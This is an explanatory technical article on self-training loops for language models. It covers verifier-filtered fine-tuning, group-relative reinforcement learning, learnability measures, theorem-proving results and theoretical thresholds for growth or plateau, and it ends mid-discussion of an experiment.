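# Positive feedback in self-training loops: how solving more training problems can compound across rounds

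## What is a self-training loop, and which problems can a model learn from?

A self-training loop improves a language model using text that the model itself produced. The model attempts a set of problems, a verifier decides which attempts are correct, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the correct ones. These three steps make up one round, and the next round starts with the updated model. The verifier can be an answer key for a mathematics exercise, a set of tests for a computer program, or a proof checker for a formal proof.

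Developers use such loops because worked solutions written by people are scarce and expensive, while problems with checkable answers are easier to find. Unlike a fixed textbook, the loop's training material depends on what the model can already do, so a better model produces different, and possibly better, material for the next round. How far this feedback goes depends a good deal on which problems the current model can learn from.

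### One round

Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at the problem "Add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are divisible by 3", whose answer is 63. The model writes each solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the eight solutions will usually all differ. Suppose two attempts list the right six numbers and reach 63, three leave out 18 and answer 45, two include 21 and answer 84, and one makes an addition error and answers 61.

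The verifier compares each final answer with 63, giving the two correct attempts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. It checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reached 63 through two cancelling mistakes would also get a reward of 1, and the model would train on bad reasoning.

The simpler kind of update is fine-tuning on accepted solutions. It discards the six failures and trains the model on the two correct solutions, raising their probability token by token, as if a teacher had written them. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) did this with Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH, a collection of competition problems with 7,500 for training. They drew 32 attempts at each problem and kept at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set. About 5,000 of the problems produced at least one correct solution, and the other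 third added no training examples.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, which raises or lowers the probability of an attempt according to a numerical reward. The version most relevant here compares attempts at the same problem with one another. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and it replaces the raw reward with a group-relative advantage:

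advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from changing any token's probability.

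With group comparison, a model can also learn from failed attempts, whereas fine-tuning discards them and reinforces every accepted solution equally. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO, which uses group comparison, beat fine-tuning on accepted solutions in tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. However, the GRPO runs took their rewards from a learned scoring model, while the fine-tuning runs used plain answer checking, so the result does not isolate the value of learning from failures.

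### Why all-wrong and all-right groups teach nothing

Here is the same formula applied to other outcomes of eight attempts.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no such attempt | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
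| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no such attempt |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, and implementations usually add a tiny constant to it so that the result is zero instead of undefined. The rewards therefore provide no signal for favoring one attempt over another.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, draws 16 attempts per problem, discards problems whose attempts are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. Without this rule, the share of problems with all-correct attempts kept growing during training, leaving fewer useful problems in each batch. Adding the rule raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. The rule was the last of several cumulative changes, so its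 effect on its own could be larger or smaller.

Like group comparison, fine-tuning on accepted solutions cannot learn from problems that the model never solves, but it can still use problems that the model always solves. Singh and colleagues, like Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *STaR*, restarted from the original model at each training step and trained it on the newest solutions. A problem that the latest model always solves may still be difficult for the original model, and training on its solutions passes on the earlier gain. Group comparison normally continues from the latest model and does not use such problems in this way.

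### Pass rate, pass@k and the solvable region

The chance that one attempt by the current model at a given problem is correct is the pass rate, p. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is pass@k. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.25, at least one of eight attempts is correct 90% of the time. With p = 0.01, that falls to 8%, and it takes 256 attempts to raise it to 92%.

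*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that putting a measured value of p into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The usual correction is to draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random selection of k of the n attempts includes at least one success. With one success in 16 attempts, the uncorrected formula gives a pass@8 of 0.40 and the corrected one gives 0.50.

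The solvable region is the set of training problems for which the current model finds at least one correct solution within its budget of attempts. It depends on both the model and the budget. A problem with a 1% pass rate is usually outside the region at eight attempts and usually inside it at 256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) relies on this, using many attempts to find problems near the edge of what a model can do.

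A problem is learnable if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. If the model's pass rate on a problem is p, a group of G attempts has a 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G chance of including both successes and failures. At a pass rate of 1%, that chance is about 15% with the 16 attempts used in *DAPO* and 47% with the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises fixed group sizes because they tend to discard hard problems that a few more attempts would have made usable, which biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. It instead spends more attempts on the harder problems.

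A model's average score doesn't show how many problems it can learn from. A model that scores 50% on a training set might solve every problem half the time, in which case nearly every group of attempts includes both successes and failures to compare. It might instead always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case all attempts in a group get the same score and comparing them provides no training signal.

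### Why p(1 − p) measures learnability

A pass/fail outcome that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variance is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and it peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. If the model makes two independent attempts at a problem, the chance of getting one success and one failure to compare is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) defines learnability as this variance and connects it to how much the model improves. For a small training step, the expected improvement is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. When the advantage is the reward minus its mean, *LILO* proves (under an assumption about which quantities are uncorrelated) that this squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model.

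They then tested the idea by having the model attempt each problem in a large pool eight times and training it only on the most learnable ones. The pool was four times the size of the training batch, or eight times the size in one case. Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, and training reached the best score achieved without this selection in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the step counts don't include the time spent on the extra attempts. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VCRL*, also select problems by the variance of their rewards and report gains on five mathematical benchmarks.

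Whether GRPO itself favours a pass rate of one half is less clear. Two papers reach different conclusions, both from correct calculations, because they measure learning differently. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the average absolute advantage, which is 2√(p(1 − p)), and concludes that the learning gain is largest at p = 0.5. Foster and colleagues conclude that dividing by the standard deviation removes the dependence on p(1 − p), because their calculation depends on the average squared advantage, which is 1 for every pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

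In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) divide by the mean absolute deviation instead, so that every mixed group has the same average absolute advantage. They also rank problems by a different score, which is one minus the success rate if at least one attempt succeeded and zero otherwise. A problem solved once in eight attempts scores 0.875 and a problem solved four times scores 0.5, so the barely solvable problems come first. There is no agreement on which part of the middle range is best to train on, but all of these scores are zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

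A high score also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn. Foster and colleagues' bound gives only an upper limit on improvement, and they found that training on highly learnable questions did not always help. This can happen with true/false questions. A model that guesses at random has a pass rate of 0.5 and the maximum possible variance, but its correct attempts contain no better reasoning than its wrong ones.

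### Origins and current use

The loop predates its use on language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it as expert iteration, for the board game Hex. A neural network, the apprentice, played against itself to produce positions. A slower "expert", which combined the network with a search through possible continuations, then found stronger moves in those positions. A new apprentice learned to imitate the expert and guided the next round's search. The resulting program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

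Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to written reasoning, using filtering instead of search. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning for each question, and kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. They saw that the loop stops improving once it solves no new training problems. To fix this, they showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. Singh and colleagues also tried this and found that it produced many more solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning.

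ReST-EM simplifies another 2023 technique, Reinforced Self-Training (ReST). ReST mixed human-written outputs into the training data and kept training the model from the previous round. ReST-EM drops the human-written outputs and restarts from the base model each round. Compared with continuing from the previous round's model, restarting gave similar results on the coding task used for training and better results on a related test.

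The group-comparison form has been prominent in published work since 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO to train a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. By 2026 the method was routine enough that *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used the DAPO variant as its default, with a reward based only on whether the model's answer exactly matched the known answer. A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, treats checkable rewards in mathematics and code as the foundation for attempts to reduce human supervision.

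Fine-tuning on accepted solutions is also still in use. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) drew ten attempts per problem and trained on a sample of the correct ones. Over four rounds, this raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 41.9% to 57.6% on grade-school word problems. The size of a round can differ greatly between the two forms. Costello and colleagues count a pass over the whole training set as a round, while a round in *DAPO* is a batch of 512 problems, after which the updated model makes fresh attempts. A single *DAPO* training run therefore contains many rounds.

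Most of these loops work through a fixed set of problems. As the model improves, more of the set becomes always-solved, and the rest may be too hard for it to solve even once. Other loops add new problems. Faro and colleagues use a program that generates puzzles, such as arithmetic puzzles with four small numbers or six larger ones, and steer it towards settings where the current model gets mixed results. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, have one model both write optimisation problems, as the proposer, and attempt them, as the solver. External optimisation software serves as the verifier. Because the model writes the problems, the supply of learnable ones also depends on the model.

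## How does solving more problems in one round help in the next?

When the model solves more problems in one round, it produces more correct solutions to train on. Those solutions help in the next round only if training on them raises the model's pass rate on problems it hasn't solved yet. In some loops the model also writes or checks the problems, and training may make it better at those tasks. Any of these effects can be weak even when the others are strong.

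### More problems yield solutions

Suppose the model has a 1% pass rate on a problem. Eight attempts then produce at least one correct solution 7.7% of the time. If training on other problems raises the pass rate to 5%, that figure becomes 33.7%. Across a thousand such problems, the number that contribute a solution goes from about 77 to about 337, with no increase in attempts.

Improvement on easy problems helps the next round much less. Raising the pass rate from 50% to 90% changes the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 99.6% to nearly 100%, so fine-tuning on accepted solutions gets almost no new problems. Group comparison has fewer usable groups, because the share with both successes and failures falls from 99% to 57%.

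In expert iteration, a better model makes the search more efficient. *Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation* applies expert iteration to programming problems, using small models that start from random weights and never train on human-written code. As these models improve, the search finds solutions to harder problems.

### Skill carries over to harder problems

Training on solved problems can raise the success rate on an unsolved one from 1% to 5% only if something in the solved problems, such as a technique or a useful intermediate step, also works in the unsolved one. A toy model illustrates how much depends on the strength of this transfer. Its numbers do not come from any experiment.

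Suppose each newly solved problem brings m others within reach in the next round, and the loop starts with 100 newly solved problems. If m = 0.5, the following rounds add 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the total approaches 200:

100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100 / (1 − m) = 200

If the first round adds 100 solved problems and each later round adds m times as many as the one before, the total approaches 1,000 when m = 0.9. When m = 1.2, the first four rounds add 100, 120, 144 and about 173 problems, and each round adds more than the last until the pool runs out. A pool of 10,000 problems would last 17 rounds. Epidemics follow the same arithmetic, with m as the average number of people each patient infects.

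In a real loop, m depends partly on the spread of difficulty in the pool. If many problems are slightly harder than the ones just solved, a small improvement lets the model solve several more. If the next hardest problems are much too hard for the model, m is close to zero however well the model has learned from its solutions. m also depends on transfer between problems, since a solution that relies on a trick specific to one problem helps with few others.

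The third is the number of attempts per problem. Suppose training raises the pass rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 1%. With eight attempts, the chance of solving it at least once rises from 0.8% to 7.7%. With 64 attempts, it rises from 6% to 47%. The same increase in pass rate therefore produces many more newly solved problems when the model makes more attempts at each one.

A constant m is also unrealistic because each round removes the easiest of the remaining problems. Even a loop that starts with m above 1 will probably see it fall, unless new problems arrive. (Formal models, discussed in the next section, derive thresholds for growth instead of assuming a value of m.)

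### The record from theorem proving

Theorem proving offers the clearest record of this process. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and researchers often run the loop on a fixed collection of statements, so they can count how many the model proves in each round.

*Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer* (Suda, 2021) gives an early example. Vampire is an automatic theorem prover that assumes the opposite of the statement to be proved and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. At each step, it chooses which derived formula to use next. Suda trained a small neural network to guide this choice, using proofs that Vampire had already found. Formulas that ended up in the proof were good examples, and formulas that Vampire had selected but that weren't used in the proof were bad ones. The loop has the same form as one that trains a language model, although this network is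 not a language model.

The pool was a set of 57,880 problems from Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics, with ten seconds allowed for each problem.

| Loop | Proofs available for training | Problems solved by the best version | Gain over previous loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no network) | – | 20,197 | – |
| 1 | 20,197 | 26,014 | 5,817 |
| 2 | 29,065 | 27,348 | 1,334 |
| 3 | 32,020 | 28,947 | 1,599 |

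Transfer clearly took place. In the first loop, the best network helped Vampire solve 6,277 problems that the unaided version had failed, and so had contributed nothing to the training data. (Vampire also lost 460 problems that it had solved before, partly because consulting the network took up more than a third of its running time.)

The gains then shrank. The slight rise in the third loop is hard to interpret because Suda also enlarged the network's inputs in every loop, from at most 2,000 distinguishable axioms to 3,000 and then 5,000. The total number of problems solved so far is a clearer measure. It grew by 8,868 after the first loop, 2,955 after the second and 511 after the third. Dividing each increase by the previous one gives rough estimates of m of about 0.33 and then 0.17, although the number and variety of runs also differed between loops.

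In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) ran expert iteration with a 774-million-parameter language model. The model proposed proof steps in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, and a search program combined them into complete proofs. Each iteration restarted from the same base model and trained it on all the distinct proof steps found so far, plus steps from human-written proofs.

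On about 25,000 statements from Lean's mathematical library, the number proved rose from 17,390 in the first iteration to 19,476 in the ninth. The success rate of a single search on theorems outside the training set rose from 56.3% to 62.6% along a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, each round adds less than the one before, and going from the first model to the second adds about as much as going from the fourth to the eighth.

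Polu and colleagues suggested two reasons for the continued improvement: the model found new proofs of statements it had already proved, and it proved slightly harder statements in each iteration, which then became training data. To test the second idea, they generated 5,600 inequalities of controlled difficulty by combining well-known ones up to six levels deep. They supplied proofs for only 100 separate, easy examples. For comparison, they also ran a loop that kept searching with the same model without retraining it.

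At the greatest depth, expert iteration proved 6 of the 800 statements, while the comparison loop proved none. Nobody had shown the model a proof at that depth or told it which problems to attempt first. It progressed from easier statements to harder ones because the easier ones were those it could prove early on. This is good evidence that solving some problems can bring others within reach. However, 6 of 800 is few, so the feedback had become quite weak by the hardest level.

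Polu and colleagues also found that the choice of problems matters. They translated 327 textbook and competition exercises into Lean by hand and added them to the pool, along with the inequalities. On a separate set of competition problems, the success rate of a single search had risen from 28.5% to 31.3% with library statements alone, and it reached 33.6% with the larger mixture. The model still proved only 100 of the 327 exercises, which Polu and colleagues took as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

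### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof used a far larger pool of problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, had a language model translate about one million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslated problems were still usable, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the statement anyway. A 3-billion-parameter network suggested proof steps, a tree search explored them, and the network trained on the proofs and disproofs the search found.

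Hubert and colleagues' scheduling program chose which problems to attempt and strongly favoured learnable ones. It gave a weight of 1 to problems that were new or had mixed results, 0.1 to those still unsolved after eight attempts, and 0.001 to those proved twelve times in a row. The search budget for a problem started at 250 simulated search steps and grew by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. These rules should raise m in the toy model, because they direct effort to problems near the edge of what the system can solve.

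AlphaProof trained continuously, so there are no separate rounds to compare. The share of statements it had proved or disproved rose steadily over about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), until only a fraction remained undecided. Its results on unseen competition problems also improved, and it needed less search to solve them. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more.

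For each problem that AlphaProof still could not solve, Hubert and colleagues built a new pool of related training problems. A Gemini model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, including simplified cases, generalisations and possible intermediate lemmas. AlphaProof then ran its usual training loop on the variants and the original problem together. The variants supply intermediate levels of difficulty that the general pool may lack, so solving an easier version can help AlphaProof solve a harder one. AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 Olympiad this way, after two to three days of training on each.

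This training also had diminishing returns. On past Olympiad problems, a search using 12 TPU-hours per problem solved 43.7%. Training on variants for 50 TPU-days per problem raised this by 10.2 percentage points to 53.9%, and the next 450 TPU-days added 4.4 points, bringing it to 58.3%. On problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, the first 50 TPU-days added 6.1 points and the next 450 added 10.6, which is more in total but much less per TPU-day.

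All three provers thus benefited from feedback, but their gains shrank, at least relative to the computing used. The results don't show whether transfer was weakening or suitable problems were running out. By the end, Polu and colleagues' model had proved 76% of the library statements, and the rest were presumably harder. Current systems with larger models and a steady supply of new problems could have a much higher m, and researchers have reported accelerating progress in some arithmetic experiments, discussed later.

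### When the model also writes or checks problems

AlphaProof's training included another kind of feedback, between the prover and the model that translated problems into Lean. Hubert and colleagues had the translator produce new translations of problems for which they already had a correct Lean statement. A version of AlphaProof with a small computing budget then tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct statement. If it succeeded, the translation became training data for the translator. This helped expand the translator's training set from about 7,000 examples to about 70,000.

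Hubert and colleagues also ran the improved translator on the original problems again to produce more statements for AlphaProof. A better prover can confirm more translations, and a better translator can give the prover more useful problems. They did not measure the effect of this exchange separately from the rest of the training, so its size is unknown.

In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) had a single model do all of these jobs. Their main tests used Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. Given only a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", the model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. It then answers the question again from scratch, once as written and once in paraphrase. The question stays in the training set only if both new answers match the first. The loop also discards questions that the current model answers the same way in every attempt,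 because it would learn little from them.

Training uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student is given only the question and writes a solution. The teacher also gets the generated reasoning and answer, and the student is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves along with the student.

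Sick and colleagues describe three ways a better teacher can help the next round. It gives the student more accurate probabilities to match, writes better questions and reasoning, and checks its own questions more reliably. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, after different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
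| MMLU accuracy | 37.5% | 43.1% | 47.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

Accuracy rose by about 1.9 points per round over the first three rounds and 1.2 points per round over the next four, then fell slightly and levelled off. If the three effects reinforced one another, they were not strong enough to make accuracy rise faster in later rounds than in earlier ones.

It is also unclear how much each effect contributed. The method lets either the improving teacher or a frozen copy of the original model write the questions, but none of the reported tests compares the two, so we can't tell whether better question-writing makes any difference. The tests do show gains from the filters. Checking answers for consistency added 2.7 points, and removing questions that were already too easy added another 2.3.

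The gain of 10.2 points over seven rounds also needs some context. It applies when the model has to choose an answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it already scored 69.9% before any self-training, and the loop added only 1.2 points. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from making existing knowledge easier to use without reasoning. (Methods such as Self-Guided Self-Play, discussed later, deal with the harder task of keeping self-written problems useful over many rounds.)

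### Do later rounds improve only because data accumulates?

Larger training sets alone might explain some of these results. Suda trained on a growing collection of proofs, as did Polu and colleagues, and more training data often produces better models. Later rounds might therefore have improved even if the new proofs were no more useful than the old ones.

Costello and colleagues designed their loop to test this. On grade-school word problems, they trained on exactly 2,000 correct solutions in each round, at most one per question, and replaced them all with newly generated solutions before the next round. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 500 test questions.

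| Round | Pass@1 | Gain in pass@1 | Pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.9% | – | 76.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 10.6 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 3.5 | 83.0% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 0.9 | 83.2% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 0.7 | 83.2% |

The model kept improving although the training set stayed the same size, so improvement doesn't require a growing dataset. The gains shrank quickly, though, and the last two correspond to only about four test questions each. A 9-billion-parameter model improved similarly, from 66.4% to 81.1% in the first round and then to 82.3% and 82.4%.

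The gains could still come from more total training, because each round continued from the previous round's model. By the third round, the smaller model had trained on 6,000 solutions. Costello and colleagues also trained the original model once on 6,000 of its own correct solutions, and it reached 51.6%, compared with 56.9% after three rounds of 2,000. This suggests that solutions from an improved model are more useful than the same number from the original. It's not conclusive, because three short training runs may also work better than one long one.

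The pass@20 column gives weaker evidence of compounding. Pass@20 is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in twenty attempts, and it should keep rising if each round brings many new problems within reach. It rose by seven points in the first round but by only 0.2 points in the next three. The later rounds mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve occasionally. If the training problems followed the same pattern, the later rounds produced few newly solvable ones to train on in the next round.

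## When does the mathematics predict growth, a plateau or collapse?

The toy model with m takes the strength of the feedback as given. Other models derive it from quantities an experimenter can set or measure, such as the number of questions per round and the model's starting pass rate. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for fine-tuning on accepted solutions. Under its assumptions, a model that starts between a lower threshold and an upper limit has a guaranteed path upwards, which levels off at the upper limit. *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (Song and Zhu, 2026) gives a simpler equation, in which a small difference in starting ability can determine whether the model keeps improving or collapses.

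### From accepted solutions to a guarantee

Suppose each round draws n new questions from the same source, the model attempts each one once, and training uses only the correct attempts. Let x be the model's average pass rate over all the questions. Liu and colleagues' argument has four steps.

Liu and colleagues start with an ideal case, in which the model has unlimited accepted solutions and training fits them perfectly. The new model would give only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the old model did. A model that was right 10% of the time would be right every time after one round. Real loops don't do this, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited number of accepted solutions.

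A standard statistical result bounds the new model's error rate. If training picks the best-fitting model out of K candidates using s accepted solutions, the error rate is at most √(2 log(K/δ) / s) with probability at least 1 − δ. Quadrupling the number of accepted solutions halves this bound.

The number of accepted solutions depends on the model's pass rate. With 5,000 questions, a pass rate of 10% gives about 500 correct solutions, and a pass rate of 50% gives about 2,500. Liu and colleagues subtract a small safety margin from the expected number because an unlucky round can yield fewer.

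The last step corrects for the over-representation of easy questions among accepted solutions. A question with an 80% pass rate gets into the training set sixteen times as often as one with a 5% pass rate, so a low error rate on accepted questions doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the whole pool. Liu and colleagues assume that all but a small share γ of the questions have a pass rate of at least c times the average. They count that share γ as failures, and the error bound for the other questions grows by a factor of at most 1/c.

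Together, these steps show that the pass rate after the round is, with high probability, at least

F(x) = 1 − γ − c_δ ν / (c √(x − c_δ' ν))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | average pass rate at the start of the round |
| n and ν | number of questions per round, and 1/√n |
| γ | share of questions that may be much harder than average |
| c | a number between 0 and 1; all other questions have a pass rate of at least c times the average |
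| K | number of candidate models that training can choose from |
| δ and δ' | probability that the error bound fails, and that the safety margin is too small |
| c_δ | √(2 log(K/δ)) |
| c_δ' | √(log(1/δ') / 2) |

The feedback comes from F(x) increasing with x. A better model gets more solutions accepted, so it trains on a larger sample and has a higher guarantee for the next round.

### The lower threshold and the upper limit

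A round raises the guarantee when F(x) is greater than x. With enough questions, this happens when x is between x₋ and x₊, two values at which F(x) equals x. Below x₋, the model produces too few correct solutions for the theorem to guarantee any progress. The guarantee cannot rise above x₊ because of the share γ and because even a very good model gets only a limited number of solutions from n questions.

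For example, if γ = 0.05, c_δ ν / c = 0.2 and c_δ' ν = 0.02, the formula becomes F(x) = 0.95 − 0.2/√(x − 0.02), with x₋ at about 0.072 and x₊ at about 0.709. A model that starts at 0.10 has the following guarantees.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed pass rate | 0.100 | 0.243 | 0.526 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.708 |
| Gain | – | 0.143 | 0.283 | 0.143 | 0.033 | 0.006 |

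The gains first grow and then shrink. Dividing each gain by the one before gives 2.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, so this ratio, which is like m, starts above 1 and quickly falls below it. Near the threshold x₋, each round multiplies the distance from x₋ by about 8.5. Near x₊, each round reduces the distance to x₊ to about 17% of what it was.

If a model starts at a pass rate of 0.06, slightly below the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that its pass rate after one round will be at least −0.05, which is useless because a pass rate can't be negative. With four times as many questions, x₋ would fall to 0.022 and x₊ would rise to 0.840, so the same model would be well inside the growing region. With a quarter as many questions, F(x) would be below x everywhere, and the theorem would not guarantee improvement from any starting pass rate.

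F gives a lower bound on the pass rate, not a prediction of the path a model will take. The model that starts at 0.06 may still improve, and the one that starts at 0.10 may do much better than 0.243 in its first round. For a model that starts at 0.80, F gives 0.724, so the theorem does not rule out a fall to 0.724 but gives no reason to expect one. The guarantee also becomes less certain with each round, because the probability that it holds after t rounds is only at least 1 − t(δ + δ'). With δ and δ' both at 0.05, this lower bound is 50% after five rounds.

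### How much depends on the assumptions?

The theorem requires a finite number of candidate models, K, which strongly affects the thresholds. With c = 0.5, the loop needs about 200 × log(K/δ) questions per round to bring c_δ ν / c down to the 0.2 of the example. If training adjusts only 13 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, there are 2^208 possible models and the loop needs about 29,000 questions per round. Developers often fine-tune a model through a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest ordinary low-rank adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million numbers. By the same calculation, training that adapter would require nearly 7 billion questions per round.

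Liu and colleagues trained larger adapters on at most a few thousand questions per round, so if we count candidates this way, the theorem guarantees nothing about their own experiments. They argue that the effective number of candidates is much smaller, since strong models need to change in only a few directions during fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues' results partly support this. By adjusting 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, they raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. However, fine-tuning on worked solutions, which is closer to what the theorem covers, reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. (Those solutions did not come from the model itself, so a self-training loop might do better.)

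The theorem also requires the candidates to include the ideal model that never answers wrongly. A small K conflicts with this condition, because thirteen adjustable numbers are unlikely to be enough to produce such a model. The idea that error shrinks as accepted solutions accumulate seems sound, but the numerical thresholds don't carry over to real training runs.

The theorem also assumes that the verifier is always right. If it accepts some wrong answers, even perfect training would reproduce them. Liu and colleagues leave this case to future work, but *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses it for reinforcement learning, using J, a measure of the verifier's reliability that equals 1 when its rewards are perfect. Training drives out wrong answers if J is positive, even though some rewards are mistaken, and drives out right answers if J is negative. Moderate verifier error therefore need not stop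 the feedback, at least in that model.

Removing the verifier can reverse the effect of adding questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies training with a self-consistency reward, which rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority answer. There, collapse appears only when training uses many questions, and Ding's mathematical model predicts no collapse if the starting model is already confident. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, more questions always improve the guarantee.

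The assumption that few questions are much harder than average probably matters most. If a model always solves half of its questions and never solves the rest, γ is 0.5, so F(x) stays below the current pass rate of 0.5 and doesn't guarantee any improvement, however many questions there are. Real pools can come close to this. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the model failed all 32 attempts at about a third of the training problems. If those problems all count towards γ, the guarantee can't exceed about 0.67.

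The assumption must also keep holding as the model improves. With c = 0.5, nearly every question must have a pass rate of at least 0.05 when the average is 0.1, and at least 0.35 when the average reaches 0.7. So the theorem assumes that progress on easy questions spreads to hard ones, which a loop needs to compound. It then shows how sample size limits growth when that transfer happens.

More attempts per question reduce the correction for easy questions. If two questions have pass rates of 50% and 5%, the first is ten times as likely to enter the training set after a single attempt at each. With up to 16 attempts, the first is almost certain to enter and the second has a 56% chance. Liu and colleagues prove that this imbalance never grows as attempts are added and that it disappears in the limit.

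### Tests on graphs and school mathematics

Liu and colleagues first tested their theory on a task whose difficulty they could control. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, a list of one-way connections among 6 to 18 points. The model had to give the length of the shortest path from one point to another, or −1 if there was no path. They chose question sets with initial pass rates from 6% to 78% and used 5,000 questions per round.

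On the easiest sets, accuracy tended to fall over the rounds. On the hardest, it was unstable and sometimes collapsed. Liu and colleagues define collapse as zero accuracy on at least one path length. Accuracy improved more steadily on sets of medium difficulty, though the improvement often slowed after the second round and levelled off clearly below 100%. More questions and more attempts per question both helped.

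They then ran three rounds with six models on GSM8K, with 2,400 new questions per round, and on easy school-level problems from the DeepMind Mathematics collection, with 400 per round.

| Model | GSM8K at start | GSM8K after 3 rounds | Change | DeepMind at start | DeepMind after 3 rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.96% | 2.68% | −0.28 | 18.89% | 36.09% | +17.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.07% | 5.61% | −0.46 | 37.00% | 54.44% | +17.44 |
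| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.39% | 13.62% | +3.23 | 55.89% | 70.42% | +14.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.12% | 20.19% | +2.07 | 74.00% | 82.98% | +8.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.52% | 30.67% | +3.15 | 85.11% | 92.78% | +7.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.59% | 43.77% | +5.18 | 97.89% | 96.69% | −1.20 |

The GSM8K scores are surprisingly low, given that Morris and colleagues list 76.0% and 88.2% for the same two Qwen2.5 models before training. The scores are low because the prompt, printed in Liu and colleagues' appendix, limits the models to the final answer and includes the instruction "Do not show steps." The models had to do several steps of arithmetic without writing anything down, so the scores are a poor measure of how well they can normally solve such problems.

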